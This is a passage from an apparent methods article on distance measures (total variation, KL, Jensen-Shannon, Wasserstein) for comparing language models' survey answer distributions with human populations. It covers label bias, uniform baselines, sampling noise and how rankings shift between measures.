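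They also re-analysed studies of wellbeing from leading economics journals to see how often spacing affects conclusions. They found that about 25% of the results could change sign under a plausible respacing of the scale, and about 60% could if any spacing was allowed. Those results are regression coefficients, not distances between distributions, but both involve a weighted sum over the cuts in a scale, and nobody knows the weights.

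### Estimating the gaps

Researchers can measure the gaps instead of guessing them. Besides the sliders, Kaiser and Lepinteur discuss a study in which respondents stated the size of each gap, and a method based on quantities that researchers can check. In that method, people rate how tall they are from 0 to 10 and then give their actual height. The difference in average height between those who chose 6 and those who chose 7 shows how large that step is. This assumes that people use scales for height and opinions in the same way. All these methods need new answers from respondents, which would be a lot of work for 1,498 questions with many different sets of options.

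Other methods estimate the gaps from how often people choose each option. Klaus Krippendorff's ordinal distance places two options further apart when more answers lie between them. For neighbouring options, the gap is half the sum of their shares of the answers. *Rating Roulette* (2025) uses this distance to measure how consistently language models grade text. Ordinal regression usually assumes that attitudes follow a continuous distribution, often a bell curve, which the options divide into sections. The gap between two neighbouring options can then be the difference between the average attitudes of people in their sections.

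The table applies both methods to H, using the public's shares alone to set the gaps.

| How the researcher sets the gaps | Gaps | Model A | Model F | Closer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1, 1, 1 | 0.100 | 0.067 | F |
| Wider between "agree" and "disagree" | 1, 2, 1 | 0.075 | 0.100 | A |
| Krippendorff's formula | 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.140 | 0.067 | F |
| Bell curve | 1.09, 0.73, 0.89 | 0.121 | 0.054 | F |

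In both estimates, the step from "agree" to "disagree" is smaller than the step from "strongly agree" to "agree", the opposite of the intuition behind the codes 1, 2, 4 and 5. But the estimates measure how the public is spread over the options, not what the options mean. The gaps would differ between Pakistan and Japan even if people in both countries understood the words identically, so a model's distances from the two populations would be in different units. The estimates also assume a bell curve, and Kaiser and Lepinteur note that ordinal regression faces much the same objections as evenly spaced codes.

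### Refusals and "don't know"

A refusal has no position on an agreement scale, so Santurkar and colleagues remove it from both distributions, rescale the remaining shares and compare refusal rates separately. The separate comparison matters because a model that refused half the time and otherwise matched the public exactly would have a Wasserstein distance of zero. Refusal rates can differ widely. People refused to answer about 1.5% of the time, while AI21's j1-grande gave the refusal option 21.2% of its probability and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 gave it 2.0%.

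Total variation can include refusals as one more option. The difference between refusal rates of 1.5% and 21.2% would then be enough to make the distance at least 0.197. A Wasserstein distance could include refusals too. If we arbitrarily placed a refusal half the length of the scale from every other answer, for example, the minimum would be about 0.10.

"Don't know" is different from a neutral answer. Someone who thinks a change is neither good nor bad has an opinion that belongs in the middle of the scale, but someone who isn't sure may have no opinion. One OpinionQA question asks whether it is acceptable for a white person to darken their skin for a Halloween costume. The options are "always", "sometimes", "rarely" and "never acceptable", followed by "not sure". The code for "not sure" is 2.5 if it counts as a neutral option and 5 if it doesn't. Neither code describes a person who isn't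 sure, because 2.5 places them between "sometimes" and "rarely", and 5 treats them as objecting more strongly than someone who answers "never acceptable".

Researchers usually drop answers like "don't know" and "unsure". *MetaPersona* (2026), which tests simulated survey respondents, removes "unsure" from a question about AI in a survey of software developers before calculating scores. This is reasonable when few people are unsure, but it can hide a serious error when many are. Suppose 30% of people say yes, 30% say no and 40% say they don't know, while a model says yes half the time and no half the time. The match is perfect if the "don't know" answers are dropped, but total variation over all three options is 0.40, because the model gives an opinion to the 40% of people who have none.

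### Scales of different lengths

Without normalisation, questions with more options dominate an average, because a model that always picks the wrong end is 9 steps from the public on a ten-point scale and 1 step on a yes-or-no question. *MetaPersona* reports Wasserstein distances in the original units of its five-point scales. This works as long as every question has five points, but readers need to know that the largest possible distance is 4 before comparing the figures with normalised ones.

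Normalising fixes the maximum at 1 but makes each step count for more on a short scale. If everyone chooses the first option and a model always chooses the second, the normalised distance is 1 with two options, 0.50 with three, 0.333 with four and 0.111 with ten. This makes sense if a step on a ten-point scale is a smaller disagreement than a step on a three-point scale, as it usually is.

Dividing the distance by the number of steps on the scale makes less sense when two scales use the same words. One OpinionQA question is about how important it is for executives to be compassionate, with the options "essential", "important, but not essential" and "not important". A question on gun safety has the same three options plus "should not be done". If everyone says "essential", the answer "important, but not essential" is at a distance of 0.50 on the first question and 0.333 on the second, only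 because the second has an extra option at the other end.

### Using a different measure for unordered questions

Any numeric codes assigned to a nominal question's options are arbitrary. Some researchers therefore use Wasserstein distance for ordinal questions and either Jensen-Shannon distance or total variation for nominal ones.

Elle's study of reward models follows this rule. Its ordinal data are 493 OpinionQA questions, and its nominal data come from PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models and their feedback on the replies. Elle considers total variation a sensible alternative for PRISM but chose Wasserstein and Jensen-Shannon distance because they are popular.

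Elle reports the two datasets separately, which avoids combining the measures. On PRISM, the seven reward models' alignment with all respondents ranges from 0.732 to 0.930, but readers can't compare these scores with those on OpinionQA.

Williams and colleagues combine ordinal and nominal questions in one average over 193 questions from the World Values Survey, using normalised Wasserstein distance for the ordinal questions and total variation for the 18 nominal ones. Because total variation is a special case of Wasserstein distance, both measures give the share of answers that must move, multiplied by how far they move as a fraction of the largest possible distance.

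Total variation gives a two-option question the same distance whether a researcher calls the options ordinal or nominal, as it should. This is a good reason to prefer it to Jensen-Shannon distance in a mixed average. With Jensen-Shannon distance, calling the question on God and morality nominal would raise the distance of the model that always answers "important" from 0.452 to 0.524.

Even so, nominal questions affect the overall distance more than their share of the survey would imply. On a nominal question every misplaced answer moves the full distance of 1, while on an ordinal question most errors are shorter. Model A's shares would score 0.30 on a nominal question and 0.10 on an ordinal one. Suppose a model averaged 0.45 on the 18 nominal questions and 0.15 on the other 175. Its overall distance would be 0.178, and the nominal questions would contribute 24% of it despite being only 9%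 of the survey. This favors models that are relatively good at nominal questions and models tested on surveys with few of them. Reporting both averages alongside any combined figure lets readers see which type of question a difference comes from.

The mixed rule also requires the researcher to decide which questions are ordinal. Several OpinionQA questions ask whether men or women are better at some aspect of leadership, with "no difference" as the third option. Suppose 10% of people say men, 30% say women and 60% say there is no difference, and a model always answers "no difference". If the researcher treats the options as unordered, the distance is the total variation, 0.40. If the researcher places "no difference" halfway between the other two, 40% of the answers have to move half the length of the scale, and the distance is 0.20. With OpinionQA's divisor, which is twice the length of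 this scale, the distance is 0.10.

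## How much of a score comes from label bias, guessing and sampling noise?

A model can come fairly close to a population's answers even if its own answers don't depend on the question. It may favour whichever option is labelled A, or spread its answers evenly over any list of options. Chance also affects the score, because the human shares, the model's shares or both are often estimated from few answers.

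### A preference for "A"

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested 43 models on 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. The questions ask about facts such as sex, education, health insurance and income. The models ranged from 110 million to 175 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), and a 2024 revision of the paper added Llama 3. The reference distributions came from about 3.2 million people, so they had almost no sampling error. Each model's answer distribution came from the probabilities it assigned to the option letters, as in OpinionQA.

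The models' answers depended little on the question. The researchers measured how spread out answers were by dividing their entropy by its largest possible value, which gives 1 for a uniform distribution and 0 for a single answer. For people, this value varied greatly between questions. They split almost evenly on sex, but most answered "no" when asked whether they had given birth in the past year. Each model's answers were about equally spread out on both questions, and larger models' answers were more spread out whatever the question.

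To find out why, the researchers shuffled the options while keeping the letters in alphabetical order, and averaged each model's answers over the different orders. They used at most 5,000 orders for long lists, and 50 for OpenAI's models because of the cost. A model with no label bias would then choose every letter equally often. They define A-bias as the probability of choosing "A" minus 1/k, where k is the number of options. On a four-option question, it is 0.75 for a model that always answers "A" and −0.25 for one that never does. All the models had substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. Further training as an assistant made little difference.

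"A" was always the first option in this test, so a preference for the letter looked the same as a preference for the first position. In a second test, on five families of models, the researchers shuffled the letters as well. Preferences for a letter were more common than preferences for a position, and stronger in the smaller models. The researchers suspected that the models favoured "A" because it often begins an English sentence, so they replaced "B" with "I", which begins sentences even more often. The small models then favoured "I". Labelling the options R, S, N, L and so on somewhat reduced the preference for certain letters, but the preference for certain positions grew.

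### What label bias does to each measure

Suppose a model, G, gives the first option on any four-option list a share of 0.70 and each of the others 0.10, regardless of wording. Its A-bias is 0.45. The public's shares, H, are again 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Model G answers "strongly agree" 70% of the time when the list is in its usual order, and "strongly disagree" 70% of the time when the list is reversed.

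| Measure | Usual order | Reversed order | Mean of the two distances | Distance after averaging the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| KL divergence, public first, in nats | 0.244 | 0.828 | 0.536 | 0.330 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance, base 2 | 0.283 | 0.550 | 0.416 | 0.346 |
| Normalised Wasserstein distance | 0.133 | 0.467 | 0.300 | 0.167 |

With the options in their usual order, model G scores better than model B on Wasserstein distance (0.133 against 0.20), even though its answers don't depend on the question. It scores well because the public happens to lean towards the first option. Reversing the options doubles model G's total variation but multiplies its Wasserstein distance by 3.5, because the surplus answers must now be moved across the whole scale.

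The last two columns show why it matters whether a researcher averages before or after calculating the distance. Scoring each order separately and averaging the distances gives 0.30 for the Wasserstein measure. Averaging the two sets of answers first gives the shares 0.40, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.40, whose distance from H is 0.167. This distance is smaller because errors in opposite directions cancel when the answers are averaged, whereas distances can't cancel because they are never negative. The first method measures how far off a typical prompt is, while the second measures the error that remains after averaging removes some of the label bias.

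Averaging over two orders doesn't remove all the bias. Model G's averaged answers still favour both ends of the scale, because each end came first once and the middle options never did. Averaging over every order would give each option 0.25, but most of those orders would scramble the agreement scale, and Pew shows respondents such scales only forwards or backwards.

### Near-uniform answers after shuffling

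When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over the shuffled orders, the base models' answers became almost uniform on every question, regardless of model size. Model G would do the same. A model that picks "A" with near certainty, whichever answer has that label, also averages out to uniform, so a uniform average doesn't mean the model was undecided on any single prompt.

Models trained to follow instructions varied more from question to question, but their answers were still generally more spread out than people's. By KL divergence, with the model's distribution as the first argument, every model was closer to a uniform distribution than to the population of the US or any state. GPT-4 came closest to people, but its answers were nearer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions.

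This test is harder to pass than it may seem. Suppose 5% of the public answer yes to a question and a model assigns 25% to yes. The table shows the distances under two measures.

| Comparison | KL divergence, in nats | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Model and public | 0.225 | 0.20 |
| Model and uniform | 0.131 | 0.25 |
| Uniform and public | 0.830 | 0.45 |

The model is closer to uniform than to the public by KL divergence, which heavily penalises giving too much probability to an answer that few people chose. It is closer to the public by total variation. On both measures, the model is much closer to the public than a uniform distribution is, so a model can be closer to uniform than to the public and still do better than a uniform guess.

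The finding also holds with distance measures other than KL divergence. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other surveys, using the score designed for each, which was Wasserstein for OpinionQA and Jensen-Shannon for GlobalOpinionQA. They left out OpenAI's models because of the cost. Every model they tested again gave answers closer to uniform than to those of any demographic group or country. They also tried eight other wordings of the census prompts and got very similar results.

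### Who looks best represented?

If a model's answers are nearly uniform, its distance from a group is roughly the group's distance from uniform, so the model will seem to agree most with whichever group is most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models appeared to better represent groups whose answers had higher entropy, both in the census data and in the two opinion datasets.

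This offers another explanation for some of the OpinionQA results. Santurkar and colleagues found that base models were most aligned with people who were moderate, Protestant or Catholic, or on lower incomes, and suggested that the models had learned from similar pools of internet writers. But these groups' answers are also the closest to uniform among groups in the same demographic category. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models represented poorly, give the answers furthest from uniform among age and marital status groups.

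Entropy and alignment are not always linked under Wasserstein distance. The earlier polarised public, with shares of 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, has lower entropy than H (1.018 nats against 1.280). By total variation, a uniform model is twice as far from the polarised public as from H (0.40 against 0.20). But by normalised Wasserstein distance, the model is slightly closer to the polarised public (0.133 against 0.167), because the model and that public both split evenly between agreeing and disagreeing.

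The Pew data also had exceptions before shuffling, when Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 Instruct models did not follow the pattern. Of the models tested, these three used the most computing power in their initial training, so the pattern may be weaker in today's far more capable models.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that label bias could also explain why models trained on human feedback appeared to shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people. The OpinionQA tests provide some evidence against this. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the options in a random order that was the same for every model. The table shows the scores of some OpenAI models against people who call themselves moderates.

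| Model | Usual order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| ada | 0.822 | 0.811 |
| davinci | 0.792 | 0.800 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.763 | 0.713 |
| text-davinci-001 | 0.716 | 0.670 |
| text-ada-001 | 0.706 | 0.655 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.705 | 0.687 |

Shuffling the answers lowers three of the models' scores by about 0.05 and moves text-davinci-003 from last place to ahead of two others. But text-davinci-003 still leans liberal. It scored 0.721 with liberals and 0.661 with very conservative people in the usual order, and 0.708 and 0.639 after shuffling. A preference for a letter would not produce the same lean after shuffling, because the letters no longer match particular answers.

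Santurkar and colleagues think the scores fell partly because the human respondents had seen the options in order. This is reasonable, since a model given a scrambled scale is answering a slightly different question. Their test also used only one shuffled order per question, so, unlike the census study, it did not average out the label bias.

### What would guessing score?

A score is easier to interpret next to the score of a model that has no information about the public's answers. The table compares models A and B from the earlier examples with two simple baselines. One assigns every option a probability of 0.25, and the other always gives the public's most common answer.

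| Measure | Uniform | Always "strongly agree" | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| KL divergence, public first, in nats | 0.106 | Infinite | 0.347 | 0.167 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance, base 2 | 0.201 | 0.629 | 0.326 | 0.250 |
| Normalised Wasserstein distance | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Neither model beats the uniform baseline on the first three measures, although model B ties with it on total variation. Model A does beat it on Wasserstein distance. The public in this example is fairly evenly divided, which makes a uniform guess hard to beat. Always giving the most common answer requires knowing what that answer is, yet it does far worse. (Under Wasserstein distance the best single answer is the median, "agree", but at 0.267 it also loses to the uniform baseline.)

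"Guessing" can also mean choosing one option at random for each question and giving it all the probability. This does much worse than spreading the probability evenly. Its average distance from H is 0.75 in total variation and 0.417 in normalised Wasserstein distance. A paper that reports a "random" baseline therefore needs to specify which kind it used.

A model can score about 0.82 on OpinionQA by spreading its answers evenly across the options, which helps to explain an odd result. The 350-million-parameter model ada scored 0.822 with moderates, while text-davinci-003, with 175 billion parameters, scored 0.705. It seems unlikely that ada scored higher because it was a better model of moderates' opinions. In tests by Suh and colleagues, a uniform distribution had a Wasserstein distance of 0.178 on OpinionQA, which corresponds to the same score of 0.822. The exact match could be a coincidence,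 because their questions and groups may have been different. Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, which lowered its score whenever people disagreed.

The 60 demographic groups set a more demanding standard, which none of the nine models met. But the groups had an advantage, because the public includes each of them. Under total variation or Wasserstein distance, a group that makes up a share s of the public is 1 − s times as far from the public as it is from the rest of the public. If women are half the population, their distance from the public is half their distance from men. The advantage is slight for a small group such as Mormons, and the smallest groups still outscored every model.

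### Baselines in the distributional alignment benchmark

Meister and colleagues reported several baselines alongside their models. The table gives total variation (lower is better), averaged over prompts that only named a group and prompts that also showed the group's answers to five similar questions. "Books" is a survey in which 346 people used a four-point scale to rate how likely they were to read various books.

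| Answers | OpinionQA | Books | GlobalOpinionQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus, stated percentages | 0.192 | 0.246 | 0.241 | 0.226 |
| GPT-4, stated percentages | 0.180 | 0.228 | 0.279 | 0.229 |
| GPT-4, option-letter probabilities | 0.499 | 0.666 | 0.484 | 0.550 |
| Uniform | 0.381 | 0.223 | 0.486 | 0.363 |
| 30 random draws from the human shares | 0.136 | 0.115 | 0.092 | 0.115 |

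The best model's overall error is 0.226, well below the uniform baseline's 0.363. On the books, however, Opus does worse than the uniform baseline and GPT-4 does no better than it. Crowd workers who estimated their own group's ratings of the books without seeing any examples also did poorly, with an error of 0.281. Both models easily beat the uniform baseline on OpinionQA, so a single baseline for the whole benchmark would misrepresent both datasets.

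GPT-4's letter probabilities do worse than a uniform distribution overall because they concentrate on one or two options. Meister and colleagues used temperature scaling to make them more even, with one temperature for each dataset and prompt type. This cut GPT-4's error from 0.550 to 0.273, which suggests that its letter probabilities contained useful information but were far too extreme. Llama 3 70B's error fell only from 0.495 to 0.469. Meister and colleagues chose the temperatures using the human answers, so the improvement shows how much the right correction could help rather than what a model could do unaided.

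The paper also reports an error of 0.712 (0.707 in its text) for always giving each group's most common answer. This figure looks too high. The total variation for that strategy is 1 minus the share of the most common answer, so the paper's figure of 0.700 for the books would mean that the most common rating had an average share of only 30%. With four options, the uniform baseline's average error could then be at most about 0.15, but the paper reports 0.223. If 0.223 is right, the error for the most common answer must be between 0.53 and 0.68 on the books, which would still be much worse than uniform.

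### Why small samples make distances larger

Even a perfect model's shares will not exactly match the human shares if either set comes from a small sample. Sampling makes some shares too high and others too low, but both errors increase the distance, so they don't cancel. The table shows the average distance between H and a random sample of answers drawn from H.

| Answers in the sample | Total variation | Normalised Wasserstein distance |
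|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.170 | 0.086 |
| 30 | 0.118 | 0.060 |
| 100 | 0.065 | 0.033 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | 0.010 |

Quadrupling the sample size roughly halves the sampling noise. This noise raises the Jensen-Shannon distance slightly more than it raises total variation, and it can make KL divergence infinite.

A small sample of people has the same effect. In the book survey, each group gave only 18 ratings per book. If a group's true preferences were evenly split over the four ratings, a model that predicted that split exactly would still have an average error of 0.166. The best result on the books in any of the tests was 0.207, so noise in the human ratings could account for much of the apparent model error there.

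Noise adds more to some scores than to others. The table shows its effect when a researcher estimates each model's shares from 30 random answers.

| Model | Total variation, exact shares | Total variation, 30 answers | Normalised Wasserstein, exact shares | Normalised Wasserstein, 30 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect match | 0 | 0.118 | 0 | 0.060 |
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.350 | 0.10 | 0.136 |
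| Model B | 0.20 | 0.262 | 0.20 | 0.200 |

When a model's share is already far from the public's, chance is as likely to narrow the gap as to widen it, but when the two match, any change creates a gap. Sampling noise therefore barely changes the Wasserstein distance of Model B, which is off by 20 points at every cut in the scale, but raises the distance of the perfect model, which has no gap at any cut. Small samples make good models look more like bad ones, and subtracting the same amount from every score would not correct this.

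Meister and colleagues use the term "knowledge-to-simulation gap" for the increase in error when a model writes 30 answers instead of stating percentages. The gap was 21% for GPT-4 and 44% for Opus. Random draws alone would raise model B's total variation by 31%, from 0.20 to 0.262, so chance could produce an increase as large as GPT-4's. Opus's increase, from 0.226 to 0.325, is harder to explain by chance.

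However, a model that writes all 30 answers in one reply doesn't have to draw them at random. It could match H exactly by choosing the four options 12, 9, 6 and 3 times. The error of 0.115 for random draws is therefore a fair comparison only for a model that draws its answers at random.

Collecting more answers doesn't correct the error if the sampling method changes the shares. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* samples its models at a temperature of 0.7, which it describes as the usual choice in survey simulations. Any temperature below 1 makes likely answers more likely. At 0.7, a model whose probabilities matched H exactly would answer "strongly agree" 46% of the time and "strongly disagree" 6% of the time. Its total variation from H would be about 0.065 even after a million answers.

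### Bootstrap intervals and split halves

A bootstrap interval shows how much a score could vary by chance. To calculate one, a researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the original data, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. The researcher repeats this many times (Meister and colleagues did it 1,000 times), and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. Opus scored 0.226 and GPT-4 scored 0.229, each with an interval of plus or minus 0.006, so the benchmark doesn't establish which model is better.

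The uncertainty the interval covers depends on what the researcher redraws. Redrawing questions shows whether a different set of questions might have changed the result, while redrawing respondents shows how uncertain the human shares are. Neither corrects the upward bias that small samples cause. When comparing two models, it is better to redraw the same questions for both and calculate an interval for the difference between their scores, because a question that is hard for one model is often hard for the other.

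Randomly splitting the human respondents into two halves shows roughly how low a score could realistically be, because the distance between the halves is due entirely to chance. With 1,000 respondents who answer like H, this distance averages about 0.042 by total variation and 0.021 by normalised Wasserstein distance. A perfect model would be half as far from the full sample, because each half is smaller than the full sample and both halves are noisy. The target for a model with exact probabilities is therefore about half the split-half distance.

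Squared measures allow a more direct correction. If a share p comes from n people, sampling noise adds p(1 − p)/n on average to its squared difference from a model's share. For the Cramér distance, which squares the differences in cumulative share, noise adds a total of 0.54/n for H, or 0.036 with 15 respondents. A researcher can estimate this amount from the data and subtract it, and it is the same for good and bad models. Total variation and Wasserstein distance have no equally simple correction, because the amount noise adds depends on how wrong the model is.

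### Testing whether the difference is real

Hong and colleagues argue that the choice of distance is arbitrary and that middling values are hard to interpret without a baseline. They propose testing instead whether the human and model answers could have come from the same distribution. They first measure how far the number of answers for each option is from the number expected under a shared distribution. They then pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and repeat the calculation for many such splits. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a difference as large as the real one, they reject the hypothesis that the distributions are the same.

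They applied this permutation test to GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to 498 contentious OpinionQA questions, using prompts that described a demographic group. If the model had matched people perfectly, about 5% of the questions would have failed the test by chance, but at least 75% failed for every group.

The study also used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap in cumulative share and so takes the order of the options into account. This again showed substantial misalignment for every group. Researchers still have to choose a measure, though, because they must decide what the test compares. The permutation test in this study, for example, ignores the order of the options.

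A test result also depends heavily on the number of answers. With 1,000 people and 1,000 model answers, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects a match if the largest gap is above about 6 percentage points, so models A (30 points) and B (20 points) would both fail. With only 30 model answers, the limit rises to about 25 points, so A would still fail but B would pass. With 10,000 answers on each side, a gap of 2 points would fail a model that most researchers would consider excellent. A pass may therefore just mean that the sample was small, and a failure doesn't show that the error matters. The tests also assume independent answers that all count equally, whereas Pew gives its respondents different weights.

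GPT-3.5 Turbo failed most often on questions that divided people, and its Wasserstein distance from people was also larger on those questions. In the census study, by contrast, models looked closest to the most divided groups. The results probably differ because the models in the census study gave nearly uniform answers, which are closest to those of a divided public, while GPT-3.5 Turbo kept repeating one answer, which brings it closest to a public that agrees on that answer. In both studies, much of the score depends on how widely the model spreads its answers.

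## Does the choice of measure change which models look aligned?

The invented models A and B swap ranks when the measure changes because one makes many small errors and the other makes fewer, larger ones. Real models may not differ so neatly. Six recent studies scored language models' survey answers with more than one measure. In these studies, large differences between models mostly remain when the measure changes, but the order of closely matched models often does not, and whether a model beats a simple baseline can depend heavily on the measure.

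### Close models swap places

Grief-Albert and colleagues used total variation and Wasserstein distance to score three base models and their assistant versions on 59 four-option Pew questions about the economy. Each model answered every question 100 times for each of seven populations: Americans in general, Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and upper-income people. The table shows averages over the seven populations. Wasserstein distance is measured in steps between adjacent options, so its largest possible value is 3.

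| Model | Total variation | Wasserstein distance | Steps per misplaced answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.415 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.263 | 0.457 | 1.74 |
| Olmo-3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.443 | 1.62 |
| Olmo-3 7B, assistant | 0.372 | 0.573 | 1.54 |
| Olmo-3.1 32B, assistant | 0.427 | 0.643 | 1.51 |
| Qwen3-14B, assistant | 0.458 | 0.703 | 1.53 |
| Uniform baseline | 0.271 | 0.582 | 2.15 |

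Under both measures, all three base models rank ahead of all three assistant versions, and each base model does better than its own assistant version in all seven populations. The study's main finding about models that answer as individuals therefore doesn't depend on the choice between these two measures.

Only the Qwen base model and the larger Olmo base model swap places. The last column shows Wasserstein distance divided by total variation, which is the average number of steps a misplaced answer has to move. Qwen has fewer misplaced answers than the larger Olmo, but they have to move further on average.

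These two models differ by only 0.011 in total variation and 0.014 steps in Wasserstein distance. Some of that difference could come from randomness in the models' answers. About 82% of Qwen's answers and 87% of Olmo's were usable, so each set of shares is based on more than 80 answers. By a rough calculation, this randomness gives the gaps a standard error of at most about 0.004 for total variation and 0.008 steps for Wasserstein distance. The total variation gap is nearly three standard errors, and the Wasserstein gap is a little under two.

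The choice of questions probably adds more noise. With 59 questions, a gap of 0.011 would reach two standard errors only if the difference between the two models' errors had a standard deviation across questions of about 0.04 or less. That would be surprisingly little variation for two models with average errors of about 0.27, so the swap is probably within the noise. Grief-Albert and colleagues resampled the questions 2,000 times to get an interval for each model's Wasserstein distance, but they don't report one for the difference between two models.

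The results for separate populations look more consistent than this suggests. Total variation favours Qwen in five of the seven populations, and the models tie in the other two, while Wasserstein distance favours Olmo in six. But all seven sets of results use the same 59 questions, so they are not independent tests.

A second swap appears when the models state percentages for a population instead of answering as its members. Claude Opus 4.6, which took only this test, ranks first on both measures, and the next four models are also in the same order on both. The two versions of Olmo-3 7B then swap places, with the base model ranking higher on total variation (0.278 against 0.285) and the assistant version ranking higher on Wasserstein distance (0.603 against 0.605).

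Both measures rank these two models the same way in every population. The assistant version is closer to Americans in general, Democrats and people with upper incomes, and the base model is closer to the other four groups. The averages rank the models differently only because the sizes of the leads differ between measures. For Americans in general, for example, the assistant version leads by 0.060 in total variation but by 0.178 steps in Wasserstein distance.

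### Does a model beat the uniform baseline?

The choice of measure affects whether models beat the uniform baseline much more than it affects their ranking. When the models answered as individuals, the three base models beat the baseline in 20 of 21 comparisons under Wasserstein distance, but in only 11 under total variation. The assistant versions beat it in 8 of 21 comparisons under Wasserstein distance and in none under total variation. The two measures therefore give different results in 17 of the 42 comparisons.

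The larger Olmo base model, for example, has an average total variation of 0.274, slightly worse than the baseline's 0.271, so a researcher who reported only that figure would conclude that the model does no better than an even split. But its Wasserstein distance is 0.443, about a quarter lower than the baseline's 0.582.

The uniform baseline is easier to beat under Wasserstein distance on these questions because its misplaced answers have to move farther: 2.15 steps on average, compared with 1.5 to 1.75 for the models' (last column of the table). They have to move farther because a uniform distribution puts a quarter of its answers on each end of the scale, even when hardly anyone chose one of those ends.

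Whether the verdict changes also depends on the population. Under total variation, all three base models beat the baseline for Democrats and very liberal people but lose to it for Republicans and very conservative people. Under Wasserstein distance, the only loss in these four groups is Qwen's for very conservative people, by 0.503 to 0.498. Someone using total variation might therefore conclude that base models can imitate only the left, but the difference between left and right is much smaller under Wasserstein distance.

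When the same six models state percentages, the choice of measure rarely changes whether a model beats the baseline. The measures give opposite results in 3 of 42 comparisons. In one more, the smaller Olmo base model ties with the baseline on total variation but does worse on Wasserstein distance.

### The best model changes

In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) give an example in which the leading model changes with the measure. They tested seven openly available models on the World Values Survey of 2017 to 2022. They asked each model how people in a given country would answer and read the probabilities of the option letters. They then fine-tuned each model on human answers, using KL divergence as the loss, and tested it on countries or questions left out of training.

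The table shows averages over five test sets. Higher is better in the Jensen-Shannon column, which gives a similarity, and lower is better for the normalised Wasserstein distance. Cao and colleagues call the Jensen-Shannon measure a divergence but cite Durmus and colleagues, who used the square root of the divergence, so it isn't clear which version the column is based on.

| Model | Jensen-Shannon similarity, before | Wasserstein, before | Jensen-Shannon similarity, after | Wasserstein, after |
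|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.765 | 0.101 | 0.812 | 0.075 |
| Vicuna 1.5 13B | 0.754 | 0.095 | 0.819 | 0.071 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 0.749 | 0.098 | 0.808 | 0.078 |
| Distil-Qwen 14B | 0.721 | 0.100 | 0.826 | 0.075 |
| Distil-Qwen 32B | 0.701 | 0.110 | 0.822 | 0.078 |
| Distil-Qwen 7B | 0.648 | 0.109 | 0.801 | 0.081 |
| Llama 3 8B, Instruct | 0.613 | 0.136 | 0.823 | 0.067 |

Before fine-tuning, the Llama base model ranks first of the seven models by Jensen-Shannon similarity but fourth by Wasserstein distance, where Vicuna 13B ranks first. Llama has the higher Jensen-Shannon similarity on all five test sets, while Vicuna 13B has the lower Wasserstein distance on four and ties on the fifth. The test sets share questions and a few countries, so they are weaker evidence than five independent results, but the pattern doesn't seem to result from averaging across them.

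A clear lead on one measure can also disappear on the other. Distil-Qwen 32B leads Distil-Qwen 7B by 0.053 on Jensen-Shannon similarity, more than the gap between first and fourth place, but trails it by 0.001 on Wasserstein distance.

After fine-tuning, Distil-Qwen 14B looks most aligned by Jensen-Shannon and Llama 3 Instruct by Wasserstein distance. Distil-Qwen 14B's lead is only 0.003, which is too small to mean much. Llama 3 Instruct's Wasserstein distance is 0.008, or about a tenth, lower than Distil-Qwen 14B's.

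The fine-tuned Distil-Qwen results also look odd. Each of the three models gets its best Jensen-Shannon score and its worst Wasserstein score on the same test set, new questions asked in 11 countries with medium GDP. The other four models do best under both measures on familiar questions in those 11 countries. Columns in the wrong order could produce this pattern, and if that is the only problem, the averages are still correct. Without the three Distil-Qwen models, the two measures rank the fine-tuned models identically, but before fine-tuning, the Llama base model would still fall from first place under one measure to third under the other.

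The main conclusion of Cao and colleagues holds whichever measure is used, because fine-tuning improves all seven models on both. Fine-tuning also narrows the differences between the models. Llama 3 Instruct rises from last on both measures to second on one and first on the other.

A smaller finding does depend on the measure. To check whether the models used the country's name in the prompt, Cao and colleagues replaced it with that of another country chosen at random. Before fine-tuning, with the right country in the prompt, six of the seven models score higher on Jensen-Shannon similarity than with the random one. On Wasserstein distance, only two do better, three tie and two do slightly worse. All these differences are tiny. After fine-tuning, all seven do better with the right country on both measures.

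Cao and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 Instruct with four losses. The model trained on KL divergence had an average Jensen-Shannon similarity of 0.823, against 0.778 for cross-entropy, 0.771 for Jensen-Shannon and 0.756 for Wasserstein distance. They reported only Jensen-Shannon similarity for this test, and the Wasserstein model, which came last, wasn't trained to improve it. The cross-entropy result is puzzling, because cross-entropy and KL divergence should train a model in the same way if the target is the full distribution of human answers. The gap suggests that the cross-entropy version used a different target, such as the most common answer, or that results vary considerably between training runs.

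### Rare answers and the chi-square score

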